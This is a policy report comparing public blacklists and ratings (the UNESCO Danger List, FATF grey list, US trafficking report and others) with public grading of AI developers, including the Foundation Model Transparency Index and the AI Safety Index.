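Even the effect of World Heritage status is uncertain. Researchers have produced hundreds of estimates of whether it attracts more tourists, with inconsistent results. *World Heritage Sites in developing countries* (Hosseini, Stefaniec and Hosseini, 2021) uses data envelopment analysis, which compares how efficiently units such as countries turn inputs into results. The technique can rank countries by performance, but it can't separate the effect of a listing from the wars, poverty or weak institutions that often come with one.

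Bertacchini, Revelli and Zotti (2024) used a better design to study how World Heritage status affects incomes and property values in Italy. They looked only at municipalities with sites on Italy's official list of future candidates, so every site was a plausible choice and the year each one succeeded was partly a matter of chance. This let them compare places that had gained the title with similar places still waiting for it.

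The same approach would be difficult to apply to the Danger List, because sites don't wait in an official queue to be listed and the timing of listings isn't random. Excluding listings caused by war or requested by governments, researchers would also have only a few dozen cases in which the Committee listed a site because of a project its government wanted. These cases span almost 50 years and include places as different as a German cathedral and a Central American reef.

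## Which other public lists have changed conduct, and why

Researchers have had more success measuring the effects of other public lists, which cover more cases than the Danger List. These lists differ in the consequences a country or company can expect from being listed.

| List | Who names whom | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| FATF grey list | An intergovernmental body names countries with weak controls on money laundering | Slower and dearer dealings with foreign banks, or a place on the blacklist |
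| Trafficking in Persons report | The US State Department grades governments | Cuts in American aid, though rarely |
| Human rights criticism | UN bodies, governments, campaigners and journalists name abusive governments | Usually nothing definite |
| Workplace safety press releases | A US regulator names employers it has fined | Trouble with workers, further inspections |
| Environmental ratings | Private agencies rate companies | Some investors avoid the shares |
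| Doing Business (ended 2021) | The World Bank ranked countries by their business rules | Investors might go elsewhere |

Kelley and Simmons's *Politics by Number* (2015) describes several ways a list can put pressure on a government. Voters and campaigners at home may demand action, officials may worry about their standing among colleagues, and investors may take their money elsewhere. Companies also have to consider how their employees will react. With most lists, there is also the possibility that harsher measures will follow.

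### Banks and investors

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and its rules are not legally binding. Roughly once a decade, a team of about five experts reviews each country's laws, visits for two weeks and writes a report for FATF members to discuss and adopt. A country with enough failing ratings becomes eligible for the grey list, but it first gets time to improve.

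A country on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey list has promised to carry out an action plan. The blacklist is for countries such as Iran and North Korea that have not cooperated, and the FATF can ask its members to take measures against them. The grey list had 22 entries in February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *FATF updates regarding high-risk jurisdictions and jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026). In June, the FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and removed Algeria and Namibia (FATF, 2026).

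Like the Danger List, the grey list carries no formal penalty, but countries leave it more often and sooner. By October 2024, the FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and territories, and 85 of them (76%) had made the required reforms and left, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency, while about 45% of danger listings have ended in recovery. The FATF added South Africa to the grey list in February 2023 and removed it in October 2025, after the country completed its action plan (FATF, 2025). Sites that leave the Danger List have typically spent about nine years on it.

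The comparison makes the FATF look better than it should, because most of its conditions concern laws and government agencies. A finance ministry can still draft a law during a civil war, when restoring a national park is impossible.

Julia Morse, a political scientist, argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that the penalty for being listed comes from banks. Regulators require banks to scrutinize risky customers and fine banks heavily if they don't, but it is often unclear which customers are risky, so an official list of countries is a convenient guide. Payments to and from listed countries become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks leave. Local banks then press their own government for stricter rules, which they seldom do otherwise.

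In a talk about her later book, Morse said that fewer than ten countries had laws against terrorist financing in 2001 and that only about 20 had strong ones in 2009. The FATF began issuing its current lists in 2010, and by about 2015 more than 100 countries had strong laws. Nearly all listed countries passed a strong law within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries.

Part of that gap follows from the list's own rules, which required a country to fix its laws before it could be removed. Germany, which was not listed and so faced no such condition, was slow to pass a comprehensive law. The figures are therefore good evidence that governments will meet a written condition to leave a list, but weaker evidence of why they want to leave.

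Researchers disagree about whether banks and investors punish listed countries. Morse estimated that lending by foreign banks fell by about 15% after a listing. Other researchers reran her model and found that missing data had cut the number of listed countries in it from 47 to ten. With all 47 included, the estimated fall was only 2% or 3% and no longer statistically significant. They also tried a newer method and looked at direct investment, portfolio investment and World Bank aid, but found no clear effect. However, their estimates with the newer method were too imprecise to rule out a fall in lending as large as the one Morse found.

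*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, reported a much bigger effect. It used data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and lasso, a machine learning technique, to choose among the many other factors that might explain changes in investment. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joined the list, which is a large drop for a list without penalties. However, the estimate is based on a small number of listings, and inflows recovered quickly.

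The newest estimate is smaller. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, covered 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. It found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP after listing. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed. The losses fell mainly on emerging and developing economies and those most open to trade and foreign capital.

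Part of their analysis measures only the sudden change in inflows when the FATF publishes its decision, which makes it harder to mistake a country's existing problems for an effect of the list. Inflows fell then too, by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. A listing therefore probably costs open, emerging economies some foreign money, though less than the IMF paper suggests.

Governments may be reacting more to the loss they expect than to the actual loss. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes how businesses and campaigners use the threat of economic harm to push governments to comply. Governments, in turn, use the same threat to overcome opposition to new laws. Yet compliance specialists told the researchers who reran Morse's model that banks deal with dozens of lists and buy detailed data on individual customers. None of the 107 questions in a standard questionnaire that large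 international banks use to vet one another is about the FATF's lists.

Governments similarly warn that a Danger List listing will drive tourists away, but Day found no sign of this. A market reaction is more dependable when investors have written the list into their own rules, as Deutsche Bank had done with World Heritage status before the dispute over the coal port near the Great Barrier Reef.

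Market pressure can also harm people who had no part in a country's failings, often migrants sending money home. Morse points out that nobody can control how banks respond to a listing. Some have left poor countries altogether, and for a time no foreign bank would deal with Vanuatu or Nauru.

It is also unclear whether the new laws have made anyone safer. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* reports preliminary results in which terrorism was still increasing three years after a country was listed. Morse says attacks become fewer and less deadly after a country passes a strong law, but she doesn't claim the law is the cause. Countries where terrorism is already growing are more likely to attract the FATF's attention, so neither result shows whether the laws work.

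### Voters, campaigners and officials

The US State Department has published a report on human trafficking every year since 2001. The report puts governments in three tiers according to their efforts to stop trafficking, and in 2004 the department added a watch list just above the bottom tier. A country with a low grade can lose American aid, but waivers and existing sanctions mean that this rarely happens.

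Kelley and Simmons studied which countries criminalized all forms of trafficking between 2000 and 2011. They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a country is to act in a given year if it has not already done so. Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to act as countries outside it. Being on the watch list also made a country more likely to pass such a law.

Kelley and Simmons found little sign that the State Department had picked countries that were about to act anyway. The department mainly added countries where trafficking was serious and information was available. Those with the worst grades tended to be more corrupt and less free, which should have made reform harder. But these countries were also more likely to have ratified the UN's trafficking protocol and to have campaign groups working on the problem. Kelley and Simmons adjust for both factors but accept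 that their analysis can't prove cause and effect.

The test is hard to repeat because the report now covers nearly every country. It covered 187 in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Department’s Trafficking in Persons Report*.

Just being in the State Department's report seemed to matter, whereas most states with World Heritage sites have been through reactive monitoring, apparently without much embarrassment. The difference may be that the State Department grades each government every year, and journalists can compare a country's grade with its neighbours'. A state-of-conservation report covers one site, has no grade and appears only when there is a problem.

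The report seems to work partly through people inside the countries it covers. In Israel, the government set up committees after the report drew attention to trafficking there, and later passed a comprehensive law and adopted a national plan, according to Kelley (2017), in *Israel*. In 2004, a Honduran newspaper called for better policies, citing both the possible loss of American cooperation and the country's legal and moral duty to act. Because both motives can operate at once, it is hard to say how much the threat to aid contributes.

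*From Scrutiny to Shame* (2012), an earlier draft of the trafficking study, found that aid made shaming more effective, but that inclusion in the report and a poor grade each had an effect apart from aid. This is some of the best evidence that naming can work without money behind it. But governments have many reasons besides aid to care what Washington thinks, and a campaign group that published the same grades might have had much less influence.

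Pride matters too. In 2008 Oman's government was so angry about its trafficking grade that it called off a meeting with American officials on civil nuclear cooperation. According to *Scorecard Diplomacy and Reputational Concerns*, the opening chapter of Kelley's 2017 book, the US embassy reported that the sultan felt dishonoured. Oman still passed a law against trafficking later that year, so an angry reaction doesn't necessarily mean that a listing has failed.

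All these results concern laws. Criminalising trafficking is a reasonable first step, but a government can pass a law to improve its grade and then do little to enforce it.

### Friends and rivals

Public criticism of human rights abuses comes closest to naming without consequences, and the results are worse. Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) examined 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Governments that were publicly criticized reduced some violations but continued or sometimes increased others.

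One of her explanations is that governments can stop some abuses more easily than others. A president may find it easier to allow an election than to stop the police from torturing suspects. Some governments also make a visible improvement in one area to offset repression in another, much as Suriname drew up conservation plans for Paramaribo while the parliament hall was being built.

OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* reports that criticism by human rights organisations did not improve a government's conduct by itself, but it helped when there were also human rights groups inside the country, or when other governments and international organisations joined in. The effect was larger when both were present. Snyder (2019), a political scientist, considers the evidence that shaming works weak and the theory behind it even weaker.

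Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that shaming can provoke a backlash and make abuses worse. In an essay for Public Seminar, she explains that its effect depends largely on who is criticising. Criticism from a friend or ally is more credible and therefore more effective, but allies are reluctant to offer it, while rivals criticise each other all the time. Shaming is therefore most common where it is least likely to work, because a government can easily turn a rival's criticism into a reason for defiance.

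A rival may not mind this outcome. In *Beyond the Backlash*, a review of Terman's book, Cronin-Furman (2025) highlights the argument that those who shame a government often care little about improving its conduct and may simply want to damage the government.

Backlash is a real risk, but its size is uncertain because critics tend to focus on governments whose abuses are already getting worse. Further abuse after the criticism therefore doesn't prove that the criticism caused it. Terman also used survey experiments, which are less open to this objection, but they measure how people react to criticism, not what their government does next.

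Terman's argument helps explain a weakness of the World Heritage Committee. Criticism from a government's friends would carry the most weight, but its many friends on the committee often help it avoid a listing, as Spain did for Australia. The advisory bodies' criticism is harder to dismiss because they are not rivals of any government, though they have no vote.

### Employees and competitors

The most convincing test of publicity comes from American workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, a federal regulator, began sending local media and trade publications a press release when it fined an employer at least $40,000 for breaking safety rules, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020).

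*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used that cut-off as a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. Any sharp difference in later outcomes between employers just above and just below the cut-off is therefore likely to come from the publicity, not from the fine or the original offence.

Johnson found that after a press release about one workplace, other workplaces complied much better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. The regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement in compliance. A study of any public list would miss this effect if it followed only the named offenders. Researchers studying whether the Danger List works have mostly looked at the listed sites, so they may have missed governments that cancelled a planned tower after seeing what happened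 to Vienna.

Employers seem to have worried that their workers might respond to bad publicity in ways that cost the company money. Johnson told the American Economic Association that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the effect, though workers can also publicise bad practices on social media.

Publicity was not the only pressure on employers, because each press release was also a reminder that a regulator was inspecting workplaces in the area and imposing large fines. The cut-off separates the effect of the press release from that of the named employer's fine, but it can't show whether neighbouring employers feared bad publicity or an inspection. The same might not happen in an industry with a handful of large companies, where everyone already knows about everyone else's failings.

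Environmental ratings of companies work more slowly. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied ratings meant for investors who want to avoid polluters. A major agency had begun rating more companies, so the newly rated ones could be compared with others. *Shamed and Able* (2007), an earlier version of the paper, covered more than 650 American firms and found that those with cheap ways to improve responded most. According to Boston College's summary of the research, companies with poor ratings and those in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve.

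Two other researchers, Sharkey and Bromley, tracked toxic emissions at companies that the same agency, KLD, began to rate between 2001 and 2004. Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters* reports that companies responded to being rated whatever rating they received, but those with poor ratings cut their emissions more than those with good ones. Sharkey and Bromley also examined whether a company behaves differently when an agency is rating many of its rivals.

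Good ratings can also make conduct worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) summarises a study of some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that companies with favourable ratings went on to perform worse. This seems to conflict with the finding that any rating helped, although the studies cover different periods and kinds of conduct. The result fits Morrison and colleagues' account of Australia, whose ministers used each favourable decision on the Great Barrier Reef as proof that they were doing enough.

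A list that names only the worst cases avoids this problem because it gives nobody a good mark. But it gives those just above the cutoff little reason to improve, unless they think they might be listed next.

### Fear of the next step

The Philippines shows how much depends on what a government thinks will happen next. Lending by foreign banks hardly changed when the FATF put the country on the grey list, according to Morse. It dropped sharply later, when the FATF threatened to move the country to a more serious list. Companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad, an important source of income for the country, then strongly supported reform.

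Turkey was a harder case because it put off changing its law even though it was a member of the FATF. The government acted only after the FATF threatened to suspend the country's membership.

The possibility of a further penalty also helps explain some of the other results. The possible loss of American aid made poor trafficking grades more effective, even though the government seldom withheld aid. Highly regulated companies responded more to environmental ratings, presumably because they had more to fear from officials who might read the ratings. In both cases the penalty could be useful even if officials rarely imposed it.

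The World Heritage Committee has weaker threats available. Short of deleting a site from the World Heritage List, it has no way to make a second or fifth year on the Danger List worse than the first. When Vienna made slow progress, the Committee's main response was to keep the city on the Danger List.

### Lists worth manipulating

Governments that respond to a public list also have a reason to try to influence it. The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments took it seriously. India set a national goal of reaching the top 50, and rose from 142nd to 63rd between the 2015 and 2020 editions.

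Some of this effort led to real reforms. But the report measured the rules only in a country's largest business city, or two cities in the most populous countries, so a government could climb the ranking without improving anything elsewhere.

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking turned out to be unreliable. In 2020 the Bank found irregularities in its data on China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The 2018 edition had ranked China 78th when it should have been 85th. A law firm that investigated for the Bank concluded that senior leaders had pressured staff to improve China's position while the Bank was asking its member states for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected the findings about her role. The Bank ended the report in September 2021. Its replacement, Business Ready, scores countries on separate topics and has no overall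 ranking.

The trafficking report has had similar problems. The Heritage Foundation's *A Call to Review Evaluation Methods in the Trafficking in Persons Report* describes how critics suspected political motives when the State Department raised the grades of Malaysia and Cuba in 2015. Malaysia was negotiating a Pacific trade agreement with the United States, and Congress had just made it harder to approve such deals with countries in the bottom tier. Reuters reported that year that senior diplomats had overruled the department's trafficking analysts on 14 of 17 disputed grades.

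Both organisations collected the data and decided the grades in private, and both had other business with the governments concerned. Outsiders learned about the pressure only through leaks and investigations. The World Heritage Committee is at least as political, but UNESCO publishes the experts' draft before the governments vote on it. Publishing the draft doesn't prevent political decisions, but it makes them easy to recognise. Anyone can see, for example, that the experts proposed seven danger listings in 2021 and that the Committee adopted none.

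### When naming alone is weak

The grey list and the trafficking report have consequences and good results, while human rights criticism has few consequences and poor results. This difference in results may not be due to penalties alone, because the studies measured different things. A government can pass a law against terrorist financing within months, whereas ending torture means controlling thousands of police officers and soldiers, and may threaten the government's hold on power. If researchers had counted new laws against torture instead, human rights criticism might look more successful. Similarly, Australia banned dumping at the Great Barrier Reef but has not cleaned up its rivers.

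The results therefore differ partly because some tasks were harder than others. Still, naming without a penalty seems weak in several situations.

A government or company that has no critics at home can usually wait for the attention to pass. This is clearest in the human rights research, but it also applies to the Danger List. Residents, opposition parties and courts kept Vienna's Heumarkt dispute going between Committee sessions. Without them, the listing would have been news for a few days each year.

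Naming also does little when the target values the conduct more than its reputation. Listing did not sway Dresden, which wanted its bridge, or Liverpool, which wanted investment. Consistent with this, Chatterji and Toffel found that the companies that responded most were those that could improve cheaply.

Criticism may even strengthen the target's position at home if the target can portray its critic as an enemy or a competitor. A committee of governments will not always look neutral to the state it is criticising, as Israel's rejection of the 2026 listings in Lebanon and the West Bank shows. The problem would be worse for a list run by one country or by a rival company.

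Kelley and Simmons argue that a watch list is powerful because it clearly separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct. A long report with many findings lets a government quote only the favourable ones.

Some evidence suggests that naming needs less support than this. Companies cut emissions after a private agency rated them, although the agency could not fine anyone. Inclusion in the trafficking report made new laws more likely even after researchers took aid into account. Press releases improved safety by more than the fines alone would have. But in each case, those named had someone whose reaction mattered to them. Investors could sell the polluters' shares, the trafficking grades came from a superpower, and workers could make trouble for an unsafe employer.

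For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a large customer, an insurer or its own researchers, who are hard to replace. This is an inference from the other lists, and it depends on those people checking the list and being willing to act on it. The FATF's experience shows that even banks may do so less than people assume.

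## How AI developers have responded to public ratings

University researchers and campaign groups already grade AI developers in public, although they can't fine a company or keep its products off the market. They grade a whole company on its openness or safety practices, whereas a danger list would name a particular deployment and set out what has to change before it is removed from the list. Still, these ratings have existed for long enough to show how developers respond to them.

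### Three editions of a transparency index

The best repeated measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It covers developers of foundation models, the large AI models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. A developer gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it publishes about its main model, such as where the training data came from or how it tested the model for risks. Because the index measures openness, a developer could score well by frankly describing a dangerous model.

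Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give results for all three editions.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Indicators | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Raters searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same 100 | Companies wrote reports for the raters |
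| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 7 companies wrote reports; raters compiled the other 6 |

The official summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists the latest 17-point fall as its first key finding. Much of that fall comes from changes to the index. The raters made several indicators stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The raters also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged under 22 points. The nine companies that appear in both of the last two editions lost only about six points on average.

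That average combines large rises and large falls. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. (The paper gives slightly different 2025 scores for Meta and Anthropic in different places.) Stricter indicators can't explain all of the losses. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but disclosed nothing about its supplier in 2025.

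### Whether scoring prompted disclosure

The clearest evidence that public ratings lead developers to disclose more comes from the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues rated companies again six months after the first edition, using the same 100 indicators. This time they asked companies to report on themselves and let them include information they had never published. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that had also been in the first edition released some. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of their points. The companies published it in reports that the raters had requested, so most of it would probably not have appeared that spring otherwise.

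Some of these disclosures were minor. For example, several companies clarified that they didn't use human labour to create training data. Some of the openness was also temporary. AI21 Labs reported the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but withheld both in 2025.

In 2025, the raters again sent each company its draft scores and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their information on an average of about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost ten points. Part of that gain must come from already public facts that the raters had missed, so it overstates how much the companies newly disclosed.

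Companies are also cooperating less. Fourteen wrote reports in 2024, but when the raters approached 23 companies in 2025, only seven agreed to write one. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it doesn't consider itself an AI developer.

Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as the others. They were already somewhat more open, averaging 4.6 points against 3.5 on six indicators that outsiders could check without the companies' help. But that gap is much smaller than the gap in overall scores, so taking part probably also led them to disclose more.

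### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, gives AI companies letter grades for safety. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got the highest grade of six companies, a C, and Meta failed, according to a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which quotes a magazine article on the results. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers nine companies. The institute's website still listed it as the current edition in early December 2026.

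The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators, grouped into six areas such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. They also send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then grade the areas they know about, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades.

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the 2026 survey | Has published a safety framework |
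|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No | No |

Only Meta improved its grade. OpenAI's apparent fall may be due to rounding, because the institute lists its grade as a C+ in one place and a C in another. The institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one reviewer, so small grade changes between editions mean little.

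Bad publicity had no consistent effect. When the Winter 2025 edition came out, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for some of the worst grades possible. Meta then published a more detailed safety framework (a document setting out how a company will identify and control severe risks) and moved from sixth place to fourth. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the index began, did not return the survey.

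A company that expects a bad grade has little reason to help the people grading it. Answering the index's survey is one of its 37 indicators, which gives companies a slight incentive to respond. The survey has revealed some information, including details of whistleblowing policies that companies had not published.

Even the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry, but the company still ranked first, with the same C+ as before.

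### Promises made to governments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

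The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

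This was a single round of scoring, so it can't show whether any company improved. The 2025 transparency index provides a rough follow-up on model weights, finding that eight of 13 companies described how they protect them. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that their index prompted, although the two studies cover different sets of companies.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. According to the AI Safety Index, five of the nine companies it covers had done so by June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, made the promise in Seoul but had no framework two years later. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates the content of the frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. By then, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which assessed what companies were doing to prevent catastrophes, had not been updated since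 September 2025, an example of how a list that depends on a few volunteers can lapse while the promises it tracks are still in force.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing safety document

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's limits and safety tests. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and accused Google of breaking its promises to the US government.

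On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published a model card.

Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. In it, Google promised a fuller technical report once the model became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, called the safety information "meager", Fortune reported. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments.

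Google's model card did not mention outside testers, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. On 28 April Google added that third parties had tested the model, but neither that update nor its technical reports over the next two months named them.

PauseAI then organised an open letter to Google, which 60 British lawmakers signed. Fortune covered it on 29 August. TIME reported that the lawmakers accused Google of failing to honour its international commitments and asked for a timetable for future safety reports. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, including those from Seoul. It also named three of its outside testers, but said it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, only after the March release.

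It is less clear than the lawmakers suggested that Google broke a promise. The White House commitments called for reports on significant new models but set no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still counted. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. Critics could then judge the company against a fixed standard, as a heritage site is judged against its statement of Outstanding Universal Value.

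The critics got a short document after three weeks and the names of some testers after five months. They had no influence over the release, and people were using the model throughout. Google's timing has since improved. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, the day the model came out. The criticism may have contributed, but the EU's disclosure rules, which took effect that August, also gave Google a reason to have its documents ready.

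### Why some companies improve and others don't

Public pressure best explains the disclosures that companies make in direct reply to a rater or a journalist. It seems to do less to raise general standards. The five large companies in the 2025 transparency index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, a list of the worst cases could matter more to them than a ranking does. But xAI shared last place in the index and also has a failing safety grade, so this effect can't be counted on.

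A company's customers probably also affect how open it is. The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues put in the same category, scored only 39.

IBM and Writer may have scored high simply because they have fewer secrets worth keeping. IBM says its model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer says its model cost $7 million to $8 million, which are small sums in this industry. The most secretive developers made the models that outsiders think used the most computing power.

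Stanford HAI, the institute that houses the transparency index, attributes the differences in scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise openness. IBM's 95 points show that near-complete disclosure is possible, but companies face different risks from disclosure. Google told the raters that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to hide training data, and admitting to a model's dangers could help people who later sue over them.

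New laws are a strong explanation for the recent work on safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google's framework now covers harmful manipulation, a risk also included in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Signatories of that code scored 11 points higher on transparency than other companies, but the code came out too late to have caused the difference. More likely, companies that were already fairly open were more willing to sign.

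Ratings can also change what companies do by shaping the law. According to Wan and colleagues, the first transparency index influenced the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. A company that ignored the raters in 2023 may therefore still have to disclose some of the information the index covered.

Evidence is scarcest on how ratings affect staff. The 2024 transparency index led some companies to set up internal procedures for disclosure, which may have strengthened the position of employees who wanted more openness, but no rater has measured this. The AI Safety Index gives some reason for doubt. Its reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not treat whistleblowers as their policies would suggest, and staff who fear retaliation are less likely to use a bad grade against their employer.

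### What a good grade is worth

The raters' best argument is that repeated scoring exposes gradual declines in transparency. Among the six companies in all three transparency indexes, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023 and were the bottom two by 2025. Without the index, few people would have noticed, because companies don't announce that they have stopped publishing something. Campaigners can also use the information. Wang and colleagues describe research, based on internal documents and interviews, which found that an older index of technology companies' respect for users' rights gave social movements material they could use.

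Critics can fairly object that such scores reward paperwork. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. In the White House study, Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, although they made no models that produce either.

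An overall grade can also hide a serious concern about one use of a model. Krishan (2026) points out in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic topped the AI Safety Index while facing questions about whether the US military had used its technology in an attack that killed about 120 people at an Iranian girls' school. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the technology. The index's reviewers criticised the company's military work, but this was one of 37 indicators. A list of deployments would have to deal with the military use separately.

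The AI Safety Index takes some account of actual harm. Its reviewers gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, citing reports that people had used xAI's Grok model to create sexualised images of minors. Other raters test behaviour directly. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the Frontier Hazard Tracker does this for AI agents.

A more basic problem is that the ratings depend on self-reports. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It often can't tell poor safety from poor disclosure. A secretive company with good security may get the same low mark as a careless one, and a company can do well by writing convincingly about procedures it doesn't follow. UNESCO also relies on governments' accounts of their own sites, but it can at least ask to send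 a mission.

The raters have interests too. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. One of its seven reviewers heads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. A company could reasonably object to losing marks for disagreeing with the people who grade it.

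The Stanford centre behind the transparency index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM got the highest score in the index's history. One of the raters co-founded an AI company, and another took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. Wan and colleagues disclose all of this and say that the partnerships did not affect the results.

Readers can partly check that claim, because the team publishes the reports it used to score each company. The Future of Life Institute also publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether one unusually harsh or lenient reviewer changed a company's result.

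## What an AI list would cover and what evidence it would need

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an AI list based on the Danger List. Proposals for international AI institutions usually draw on other models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals based on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's climate panel, the physics laboratory CERN, financial standard-setters and arms control treaties. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the conventions on cybercrime and on biological and chemical weapons.

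The closest analogue in this literature is the FATF, which publishes the money-laundering grey list. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) groups it with the UN's aviation and shipping agencies as bodies that monitor whether countries adopt good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names the same three as the analogies for a proposed International AI Organisation. A body of this kind would judge governments. It could warn about a country with lax AI rules, but a hospital choosing software needs to know which product is dangerous.

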